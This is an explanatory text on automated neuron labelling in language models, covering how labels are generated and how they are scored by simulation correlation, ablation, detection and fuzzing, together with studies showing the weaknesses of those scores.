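Bills and colleagues also experimented with explanations based on the next token. These suit neurons such as the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, for which a label based on the tokens that activate the neuron would miss the pattern. If the explainer's prompt listed each activation beside the following token, high activations would repeatedly appear next to " an".

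### Shorter prompts

A column of tokens and numbers is hard for people to read, and Lee and colleagues suspected the same was true for language models. They tried four other formats on GPT-2 XL. Summary, which did best overall, prints each excerpt as ordinary text and then lists the tokens on which the neuron was most active. This format shortened the average prompt to 959 tokens.

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, Summary raised the average simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, not a significant difference. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. Summary raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31 for GPT-3.5, but only from 4.37 to 4.40 for GPT-4. The format therefore improves a weak explainer's labels, but its main benefit with a strong explainer is lower cost. It doesn't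 remove the causes of the errors, because the explainer still works from the same five excerpts.

### Choosing the best of many labels

An explainer that gets one attempt may simply miss the pattern. Suppose it has a 10% chance of writing a good label each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good label in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^k$$

or 41% for five attempts and 93% for 25. Attempts by the same model on the same neuron are not really independent, so the true gain is smaller. One also needs an automatic way to recognise the good label.

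In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an interpretability research organisation, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer open model from Meta. They generated 25 labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. Labels for the same neuron can vary widely. Among the five candidates they show for one neuron, a label about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

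To get more varied candidate labels, the researchers used between 10 and 20 excerpts in the prompt and drew the worked example from a pool. Adding more worked examples made the labels worse, and so did asking the explainer to reason step by step. They suspect both changes made the candidates more alike. But this can't fully explain the effect of the worked examples, because using fewer helped even when the explainer wrote only one label.

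Scoring 25 labels per neuron with a large simulator would have been too slow, so the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations from a label. They then used this model to improve the explainer, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini. The explainer wrote 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best label for each neuron. After this training, it took 50 attempts to reach a score that would have taken the original model about 150. The whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

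A human expert, one of the researchers, also labelled 100 of the neurons. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The simulator had learned from machine-written labels, so it might have favoured them, but a simulator without that training also scored the automatic labels higher, at 0.38 to 0.34. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had found GPT-4's explanations worse than those of humans. In this newer comparison, the expert could see the scores and revise, but wrote about three labels per neuron, while the machine had 25 attempts. The results also come from Llama, whose neurons have a different design from GPT-2's.

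Best-of-$k$ selection can only correct errors that lower the score. Choi and colleagues scored each candidate on the 20 strongest excerpts from a separate set of text, plus five random ones. The random excerpts lower the score of a label so broad that the simulator predicts activity everywhere. But five random excerpts will rarely include a near miss like "miles from anywhere", so a slightly broad label can still be selected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the bias towards strong activations remains. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

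### Labels from a neuron's effect on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, try to make labels describe a unit's output as well as the text that activates it. One of their examples is a unit that fires on text about business rivalry and bidding, and promotes forms of the word "war". The unit seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war", which neither the excerpts nor the promoted tokens would show alone.

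VocabProj and TokenChange are two ways of describing a unit's output to the explainer. VocabProj applies the final layer normalisation to the unit's output vector, multiplies the result by the unembedding, and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random passages, first normally and then with the unit's activation held at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Because TokenChange runs the whole model, it also captures effects that pass through later layers, which VocabProj leaves out.

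Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for a model of 2 billion parameters, both methods take at most a hundredth of the computation needed to collect top-activating excerpts. They also combined the evidence, either by putting all of it into one prompt or by joining the separately written labels end to end.

To test whether a label describes the inputs that activate a unit, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. To test whether the label describes the unit's effect on output, the researchers held the unit's activation at several values while the model being studied continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". A judge model was then given the label and three sets of continuations, one produced by manipulating this unit and two by manipulating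 other units chosen at random, and had to pick the set that matched the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

They ran these tests on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In GPT-2 small they tested latents, which are the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the following pass rates, in per cent:

| Evidence for the label | Llama neurons: input | Llama neurons: output | GPT-2 residual-stream latents: input | GPT-2 residual-stream latents: output | GPT-2 MLP latents: input | GPT-2 MLP latents: output |
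|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating excerpts | 85.6 | 36.9 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 45.8 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All evidence in one prompt | 86.2 | 41.8 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| Three labels joined | 84.9 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

For the Llama neurons, labels from excerpts did only slightly better than guessing on the output test, and VocabProj added about nine percentage points. Transluce's labels for the same neurons passed the input test 89.8% of the time but the output test only 39.0%. So choosing the best of many excerpt-based labels did little to improve results on the output test.

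Output-based labels helped much less in GPT-2 small. For residual-stream latents, all three single methods scored within the margin of error of one another on the output test. Combining the evidence did help, mostly on the input test, where the pass rate rose from 44.4% to 60.4%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more detailed label gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include something that activates the unit. They caution that the GPT-2 results were noisier than the others, and they did not test GPT-2's neurons.

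The input results for neurons and latents aren't comparable. Nearly every sentence gives a neuron some non-zero activation, so even a useless label should pass about half the time. A latent's activation is often exactly zero on all ten sentences, and the resulting tie counts as a failure. This helps explain pass rates as low as 6%.

Output-based labels are also limited to what tokens can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give units that respond to a position in the text as an example of what this leaves out. Entropy neurons would also be hard to label with VocabProj, because their output vectors have almost no direct effect on any token.

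Public tools have begun to include both kinds of evidence. EleutherAI says it prompts its explainer model to list the tokens that a neuron promotes before writing a label. Neuronpedia long used OpenAI's original format, which could produce wordy labels. One example on its *oai_token-act-pair* page is "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses". In a newer version from May 2025, on Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* page, the prompt also includes the tokens that the neuron promotes most and an instruction to leave out phrases like "phrases related to".

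*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two labels to each group of neurons that play similar roles in one task. The input label describes which earlier tokens drive the group, and the output label describes how the group changes the scores of the model's likely next tokens. *ADAG* calculates both from gradients, which estimate how much a small change in one number would change another.

Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show a further weakness of excerpts. The preceding eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers the cause was often further back, so a reader who looks only at the words around the active token would miss it. In the earliest layers, a neuron's main effect was often on a prediction several tokens later.

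The labels were tested on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For eight groups of neurons, the automatic output labels averaged 0.81, against 0.65 for human labels. Automatic and human input labels scored about the same, at 0.77 and 0.78. These labels describe what the neurons do on such questions, and the same neurons may do something else on other text.

### Labels in a pattern language

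Some of the trouble comes from the ambiguity of English. Two readers may disagree about whether "units of measurement" includes "dollars", or the "mile" in "milestone", and the explainer and the simulator may also interpret the label differently. Huang and colleagues considered restricting labels to a more precise subset of English, but suggested that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better, since people would need training to read the restricted English.

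Semantic regexes, which date from 2025, are labels in a structured pattern language. An ordinary regular expression, or regex, is a formal pattern for matching text. It can specify "a number, then a space, then the word miles", but it cannot specify "any unit of measurement" without listing them all. A pattern language for neurons therefore needs elements that stand for meanings as well as elements that stand for exact characters. The made-up neuron's label might then read:

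`[number] [meaning: unit of measurement]`

This format addresses labels that are too broad, because it makes the required context explicit and a program can check the number automatically. Deciding what counts as a unit still takes judgement. The format also adds no new evidence, so if the explainer sees only the strongest excerpts, the pattern will leave out the weaker activations on dates, just as an English label would.

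### Agents that test rival labels

A researcher who doubted the label "units of measurement" would write a few sentences to try to prove it wrong. Bills and colleagues automated one version of this test with their revisions. MAIA, a 2024 system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, extended the idea to models that process images. It used a language model to generate and edit images, measure how a unit responded, and choose the next test.

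*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces a similar agent for language models. It keeps several competing labels for a unit. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the unit and 12 closely matched prompts that should not, then runs them through the model. It ranks the labels on seven measures, including how well a language model can use the label to tell activating text from other text, and how far apart the unit's activations are on the two sets of prompts. The agent then looks at where the best labels did badly and writes new ones. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both.

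The original label for one unit in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, all the revised labels mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. The matched prompts are meant to catch labels that are too broad or lack a condition. For example, a label about troubleshooting in general should fail on troubleshooting text in English.

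The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% of units when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones, and a random ranking of all five would put a revised label first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and the Claude result covers only 60 units. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected from a random ranking. The revised labels for one unit often resemble each other, so the comparison with chance is only rough, but these results are still not good evidence that revision improves the typical label. A fairer test would compare the original with a single final label on new text.

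Nearly all of these experiments used sparse-autoencoder latents in Gemma 2. The agent can also work directly with neurons, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on a model trained to have very few non-zero weights. They did not test it on GPT-2. The agent can change a unit's activation to check its effect on the output, but by default this check does not affect how the labels are ranked.

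## How a label is scored against the neuron's real activations

A good label should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict when it fires. Bills and colleagues based the simulation score on this idea. They gave the label to another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, which estimated the neuron's activation at every token of new text.

### From a label to predicted activations

The simulator's prompt begins with an explanation of the 0 to 10 activation scale and a note that most activations will be 0. Worked examples follow, each with another neuron's label and a text with that neuron's activations filled in. The prompt ends with the label being tested and the new text, one token per line, with "unknown" in place of each activation.

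The simulator never has to write an answer. Like GPT-2, it computes a probability for every possible next token at each position it reads. The program can therefore look just before each "unknown" and collect the probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_{10}$ that the simulator gave to the numbers from 0 to 10. Since "unknown" itself takes up part of the probability, the program divides by the sum of the eleven. The predicted activation is the expected value:

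$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_k}$$

Suppose the label is "units of measurement" and the token is "miles". The simulator assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 to the numbers 0, 8, 9 and 10, and the remaining 0.5 to "unknown". Leaving out "unknown" and dividing the other probabilities by 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the expected value, which is the prediction, is 8.3. An expected value also reflects the simulator's uncertainty. If the simulator gives 0 a 70% chance and 10 a 30% chance, the prediction is 3, whereas its most likely answer would be 0.

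This method covers a whole excerpt in one pass, while a slower version uses a separate prompt for every token. In both versions the simulator has only the text up to the current token, as GPT-2 does, so with a label like "fires before ' an'" it also has to predict the next word.

The method also needs a model whose token probabilities are available. GPT-4's public interface did not provide them in 2023, so Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead prompts the simulator for one number from 0 to 10 per text. Any chat model can do this, but the score no longer depends on which token in the text activates the neuron.

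### The correlation

The simulation score is usually the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$, over all tokens $i$ of all the excerpts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \; \sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}$$

*NeuronScope* (2026), a recent system for labelling polysemantic neurons, still uses this formula.

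Multiplying every real activation by 100 doesn't change the correlation, because the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding 5 to every activation doesn't change it either, because the mean also rises by 5 and the differences from the mean stay the same. We can therefore compare the simulator's predictions, which are always on a scale from 0 to 10, with the activations of a GPT-2 neuron that may peak at 2 or at 20. But a simulator could also get every level wrong and still score 1, as long as its predictions rose and fell in proportion to the real activations.

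Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions explain after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

Take again a made-up neuron that fires on a unit of measurement after a number and, more weakly, on dates. Its label is "units of measurement". Here are two short texts:

| Text | Token | Real | Simulated |
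|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ten | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | miles | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | on | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | May | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | The | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | miles | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | and | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | the | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | hours | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | passed | 0 | 0 |

On the first text alone, the score is

$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{83.3 \times 56}} = 0.88$$

The simulator missed the date, but this cost little because it got the largest activation right. In the second text the neuron is silent, since no number comes before "miles" or "hours", and the simulator wrongly predicts a 10 on both. Over all twelve tokens, the score falls to

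$$r = \frac{50}{\sqrt{225 \times 68}} = 0.40$$

If the second text had contained no units and the simulator had predicted 0 throughout, the score would have been 0.89. The neuron and the label are the same in all three cases, so the choice of excerpts alone moves the score from 0.40 to 0.89. The second text alone gives no score because its real activations never vary, which makes the denominator zero.

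### Choosing the excerpts

The neuron is inactive in most random excerpts of ordinary text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is therefore active on only about 0.01% of tokens. If the scoring text consists of ten random excerpts of 64 tokens, there is about a 94% chance that the unit will be inactive on all of it, in which case no label for the unit, good or bad, can get a score.

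For this reason, Bills and colleagues mostly used "top-and-random" scoring. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, each neuron's score came from ten excerpts, five with its top activations and five chosen at random. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason to include the top excerpts. If a neuron is polysemantic, there may be no short label that covers everything it does, and top-and-random scoring estimates how well the method would work if that problem were solved.

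Five random excerpts rarely include a near miss that would expose a broad label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* works out how rarely, for a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong. But the score can register the error only if "2001" turns up in the random excerpts, and for a share $p$ of excerpts that contain it, the chance of this is

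$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

The recall of a label is the share of the neuron's activity that it covers, and its precision is the share of the cases it covers where the neuron fires. For a neuron that fires on only one of the two years, the label "year 2000 and 2001" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5 if both years are equally common in the test. EleutherAI criticises simulation scoring as biased towards recall, using the word "stop" as its example. Bills and colleagues had found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 XL. If such a neuron were labelled just "stop", a simulator could predict a high activation on every "stop" and still score well.

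The choice of scoring text may also have influenced how the labels were written. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's scores fell when the explainer also saw weaker activations. But half of the scoring excerpts were top excerpts. A label that also described the neuron's weaker activity would have scored little better on such text, even if it was the better description.

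### The scores for GPT-2 XL

Pichat and colleagues report that OpenAI's labels scored 0.15 on average. Atkinson and Feucht give 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Scores were even lower on random text alone, and they declined towards the later layers on both kinds of text.

Bills and colleagues found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI judged most of these neurons "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, where many neurons respond to one word. OpenAI also cautioned that a high-scoring label only describes a correlation and could fail badly on text unlike GPT-2's training data.

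OpenAI looked for the more interesting neurons partly by comparing each label's predictions with those of a lookup table, which predicts the neuron's average activation on each token. If a neuron fires on "cat" wherever it appears, a label adds nothing to the table's prediction. But OpenAI also found a neuron that fires on "together" only after "get". The table predicts the same value for every "together", so an accurate label should do better. Through this comparison, the team found many neurons that depend on context, including some that respond to similes.

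A low score can mean that the label is poor, that the simulator misapplied a good label, or that no short description fits the neuron. In the 2023 experiments, labels written by people scored better than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's labels could have been better. But the human labels also scored low, so a better explainer would have solved only part of the problem. Larger simulators gave better predictions, though none matched people at the same task.

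The neurons were probably a large part of the difficulty. Bills and colleagues found evidence for this by searching for combinations of neurons that are easier to explain. They started with a random direction, which is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, and had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations. They then kept the simulated values fixed, adjusted the weights so that the direction's real activations correlated better with them, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. So the same explainer and simulator could produce high scores for suitable units. The average is somewhat inflated, because the search optimised that same score.

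OpenAI also found that models trained with a different activation function had neurons with better scores, which again suggests that low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. Scores dropped steeply in larger models. Bills and colleagues thought this might be because these models have more late layers, but they weren't sure.

A score also depends on how it is measured. Lee and colleagues selected neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, relabelled them with GPT-4 and OpenAI's own prompt, and scored them with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new scores averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator and the lack of OpenAI's extra refinement steps must account for some of this drop. Chance probably accounts for more, because selecting neurons by their scores favours those that were lucky in the first measurement. Scores from different studies are rarely comparable, and *Building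 Fast, Evaluating Slow* claims in its subtitle that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores.

### Putting the predictions into GPT-2

Correlation treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they matter to GPT-2. Bills and colleagues therefore had a stricter test, the ablation score. They ran GPT-2 XL with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and checked how much its predictions changed. The comparison is with a run in which the neuron is stuck at its average activation $\mu$. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht,

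$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\, n = s(x))\;\|\;m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\, n = \mu)\;\|\;m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ stands for the model's predictions on text $x$, and $m(x, n = s(x))$ for its predictions when neuron $n$ takes the simulated values. AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the tokens. The score is 1 if GPT-2 makes the same predictions with the simulated values as with the real ones, 0 if the simulated values do no better than a constant, and negative if they do worse. Unlike correlation, this score depends on the scale of the simulated values, so one must first convert them into the neuron's units.

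Bills and colleagues considered the ablation score the better standard, but it took a lot of compute, so they used correlation for most of their work after finding it a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, because the explainer could have been producing words that helped the simulator but meant nothing to a human reader.

Even a perfect ablation score would not support a claim about how the neuron affects the model's output. GPT-2 XL uses the neuron's real output vector in every run, so a label could be wrong about which tokens the neuron promotes without lowering the score.

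### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. In 2024 EleutherAI proposed tests that use less compute to score explanations of sparse autoencoder latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes the prompts.

In detection, a language model judges whether a whole passage fits the label. Because the answer is only yes or no, the prompt can be shorter and the model smaller and faster, which makes it possible to test on more text. EleutherAI ranks the passages that activate a unit by activation strength, divides them into ten equal groups, and draws examples from across the groups. It then adds random passages that don't activate the unit. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating passages and 50 random ones for each unit, all 32 tokens long, and shows them to the model five at a time.

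Detection exposes narrow labels better than top-and-random scoring does because it includes weaker activations. If our made-up neuron responds to dates half as strongly as to units, dates will appear among the active passages, and the label "units of measurement" won't match them.

But detection doesn't check which token activates the unit. One neuron in the GPT-2 replicas fires on the token after a comma. The label "commas" would pass detection, because every passage that activates the neuron contains a comma. Fuzzing would catch this mistake. It marks certain tokens in each passage, and a judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. In the active passages, the marked tokens are the ones on which the unit fires. In the silent passages, Neuronpedia marks random tokens in the same proportion. For the comma neuron, the marked token in an active passage would be the one after the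 comma, so a careful judge would reject the label.

The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* illustrates the task with a label about the "tight end" position in American football. A sentence with "tight end" marked counts as correct. A sentence about coaches with "about" and "men" marked counts as incorrect, even though it is also about football.

Neither test does much to detect broad labels, because random passages seldom contain a near miss. The equal numbers of active and silent passages also make precision look better than it is. Suppose the judge says yes to 90% of the active passages and to 1% of the silent ones. In a sample split evenly between the two, 99% of its yes answers are correct. But if the unit is active in only one passage in a thousand of ordinary text, about 8% of the passages that fit the label would really activate it:

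$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.08$$

Both tests also need a cutoff between active and inactive. For latents the cutoff is zero, but the activations of GPT-2's neurons are almost never exactly zero, so anyone who applies detection to them has to choose a threshold. That choice can change a label's score.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also introduces intervention scoring, which judges a label by the effects of changing the latent's activation. The paper reports that this method explains some latents that the tests based on activating text miss.

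### Sanity checks for the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought 19 methods of scoring a label into one mathematical framework and proposed two sanity checks to tell which ones work. Both checks introduce errors into a record of which inputs fit a concept. The Missing Labels Test removes some inputs that fit, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds some that don't, which makes it too broad. (The "labels" in these names are entries in the record, not explanations of neurons.) A sound method should give the altered concept a clearly worse score, but the scores from many common methods hardly changed.

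For example, suppose a neuron activates at 1 on 100 tokens out of a million and at 0 on the rest. An exact label covers those 100 tokens, a broad label covers them and 100 others, and a narrow label covers only 50 of the 100. AUC, used twice in the table, is the chance that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of another, with ties counting half.

| Measure, over all million tokens | Exact label | Broad label | Narrow label |
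|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Mean activation on covered tokens minus the mean on the rest | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUC: do covered tokens have higher activations than the rest? | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AUC: does the label pick out active tokens over silent ones? | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

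Recall doesn't penalise the broad label at all, so a test that uses only highly activating text won't either. The difference in means barely penalises the narrow label, because the 50 active tokens that the label leaves out are averaged with nearly a million inactive ones. AUC misses one error or the other, depending on which way round one computes it. For detection, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the version that misses overly broad labels. Correlation and F1 fall for both labels.

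Correlation only does this well when it is computed over all the text. In the same example, five random excerpts of 64 tokens would contain none of the broad label's 100 extra tokens about 97% of the time, and the label's top-and-random score would then normally be 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists top-and-random sampling among the practices that fail the sanity checks, along with recall alone, AUC and the difference in means. OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL have this same limitation, so a score above 0.8 is fair evidence that the label covers the neuron's strongest activations, but weak evidence that the neuron responds to everything the label covers.

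Methods that generate their own test text have often used the difference in means. In SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes passages that fit the label, and the score is the unit's average activation on those passages minus its average on unrelated text. If our made-up neuron were labelled "distances after a number", the generated passages would all contain distances and activate the neuron, so the label would score about as well as one that also mentioned weights and times.

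Human ratings can have the opposite fault and overrate a label. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most studies ask people only whether a label matches the text that activates the neuron most. This measures recall, so even a very broad label can get top marks. Lee and colleagues' raters, who worked from OpenAI's display of each neuron's activations, gave GPT-4's labels high marks. Yet in a separate sample of neurons above the same 0.35 threshold, such labels did poorly in simulation, meaning they predicted very little of what the neuron does from token to token.

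## Whether labels survive new text and interventions

OpenAI scored its GPT-2 XL neuron labels on excerpts, half of which strongly activated the neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues gave the same labels two harder tests. They first checked whether each neuron fired on new sentences that fit its label, and whether it also fired on text that didn't. They then swapped activations between sentences to test whether GPT-2 XL uses the labelled neurons for predictions that depend on the label's concept.

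### From a label to test sentences

A label like "years between 2000 and 2003" describes years, but a neuron only ever receives text. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a label as standing for a set of strings $S$. For this label, $S$ contains "2000" and "2001", and also phrases such as "the year before 2002". The label is correct for a neuron if, for every string $q$ in the test,

$$a(q) > 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad q \in S$$

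Here $a(q)$ is the neuron's highest activation on any token in the string. The condition combines the input claim, that everything in $S$ activates the neuron, with the exclusivity claim, that nothing else does.

A label can fail this condition in two ways. A false positive is a string that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, such as "2001" for a neuron that fires only on "2000". A false negative is a string that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label, such as "pizza".

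Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. These labels are OpenAI's best by its own measure, so a typical label would probably do worse.

To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence containing each one. For a label about appreciation, importance or overlooking, the list included "grateful", "crucial" and "ignore". To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which ones fit the label. For the label "color-related words", GPT-3.5 picked "green" and "silver" from a list that also contained "hawaii" and "narrow".

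The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive a token's letters separately. The researchers used a short program for those labels instead. They also removed ambiguous sentences, so that a dispute over a label's meaning would not count against the label.

### Precision and recall of the best labels

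The labels averaged 0.64 precision and 0.50 recall. For a typical label, the neuron stayed inactive on about 36% of the strings that fit the label, and half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit it. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the labels contain information about their neurons.

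Recall is harder to interpret than precision because it depends on the mix of test sentences. It would have been lower if the researchers had included more activating strings from outside the label. Neither figure measures the error rate on ordinary text, because the test gives every word on GPT-3.5's list the same weight, while in ordinary text "2000" may be far more common than "2003".

The cutoff at zero might also seem unfair, since a tiny positive activation counts as much as a large one. But Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a cutoff. With one neuron, this amounts to choosing a better cutoff than zero, and it raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. They then gave the probe several neurons whose labels had similar meanings, and compared it with a probe on the same number of random neurons:

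| Neurons used | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2, with a probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with a probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the labels hardly matter, because a trained probe can detect most concepts from any 16 neurons in the layer. Each neuron's activation carries a little information about many things, so the improvement from 0.60 to 0.73 comes mostly from giving the probe more inputs.

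A higher simulation score didn't predict a higher F1 either, with a correlation of −0.1 between the two. This is partly because every label in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, someone choosing among OpenAI's best labels couldn't use the score to pick out the accurate ones.

### What the labels get wrong

Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other labels. This fits the earlier finding that the best-understood neurons respond to particular words or word fragments.

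GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week", but the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it did not fire on days of the week that did not follow "on". The neuron seems to respond to "on" followed by one of several kinds of name, and GPT-4 identified only one of them, so the label produced both false positives and false negatives.

Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, for example "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron's activations had a similar distribution on both sets of sentences. A label about the size of a change would have been more accurate, but GPT-4 could have written it only if the excerpts had included large changes too.

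Antonyms explain only a small share of the errors. Of the 100 labels with false negatives that the researchers inspected by hand, at least six involved antonyms. For example, a neuron labelled "below" also fired on "above". In most cases, the neuron fired on a different, coherent concept with no clear connection to the label. One would expect this of polysemantic neurons, but the test can't show whether superposition is the cause.

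The wording of the labels also made them hard to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Someone reading "mentions of pizza and related food items" can't tell whether pasta should activate the neuron. Likewise, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. Removing ambiguous sentences made the test fairer, but the precision and recall figures therefore don't measure how often a label would mislead someone interpreting it alone.

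### How these labels scored above 0.8

False positives rarely affect a simulation score, because a string that fits the label without activating the neuron counts only if it appears in one of five random excerpts. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write strings that fit the label instead of relying on random excerpts to contain them.

False negatives can also leave the score almost unchanged. Suppose the ten scoring excerpts contain 640 tokens. A made-up neuron fires at 10 on five of them, all of which fit the label, and at 1 on 20 others, none of which do. The simulator predicts 10 on the five and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is then

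$$r = \frac{494.5}{\sqrt{512.3 \times 496.1}} = 0.98$$

But with a cutoff of zero, the label covers only 5 of the 25 tokens on which the neuron fires, so its recall is 0.20. The two figures differ because correlation gives most weight to the largest activations, while recall counts every activation above zero equally. Whether the 20 missed tokens matter depends on how a researcher uses the label. The label covers 71% of what this neuron adds to the residual stream in total, because the neuron's contribution is proportional to its activation. But if a researcher used the neuron to detect the concept, 20 of its 25 activations would be false positives.

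Weak activations can't explain all the errors in the real data, since choosing a better cutoff barely raised F1. For example, the neuron for minor changes fired about as strongly on major ones.

Correlation and F1 both pass the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, so the discrepancy comes mainly from the text on which OpenAI computed the correlation.

### A different corpus can suggest a different label

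Even a label that fits every excerpt may depend on where the excerpts came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this for BERT, a Google language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each collection would have suggested a clear label that the other two contradicted.

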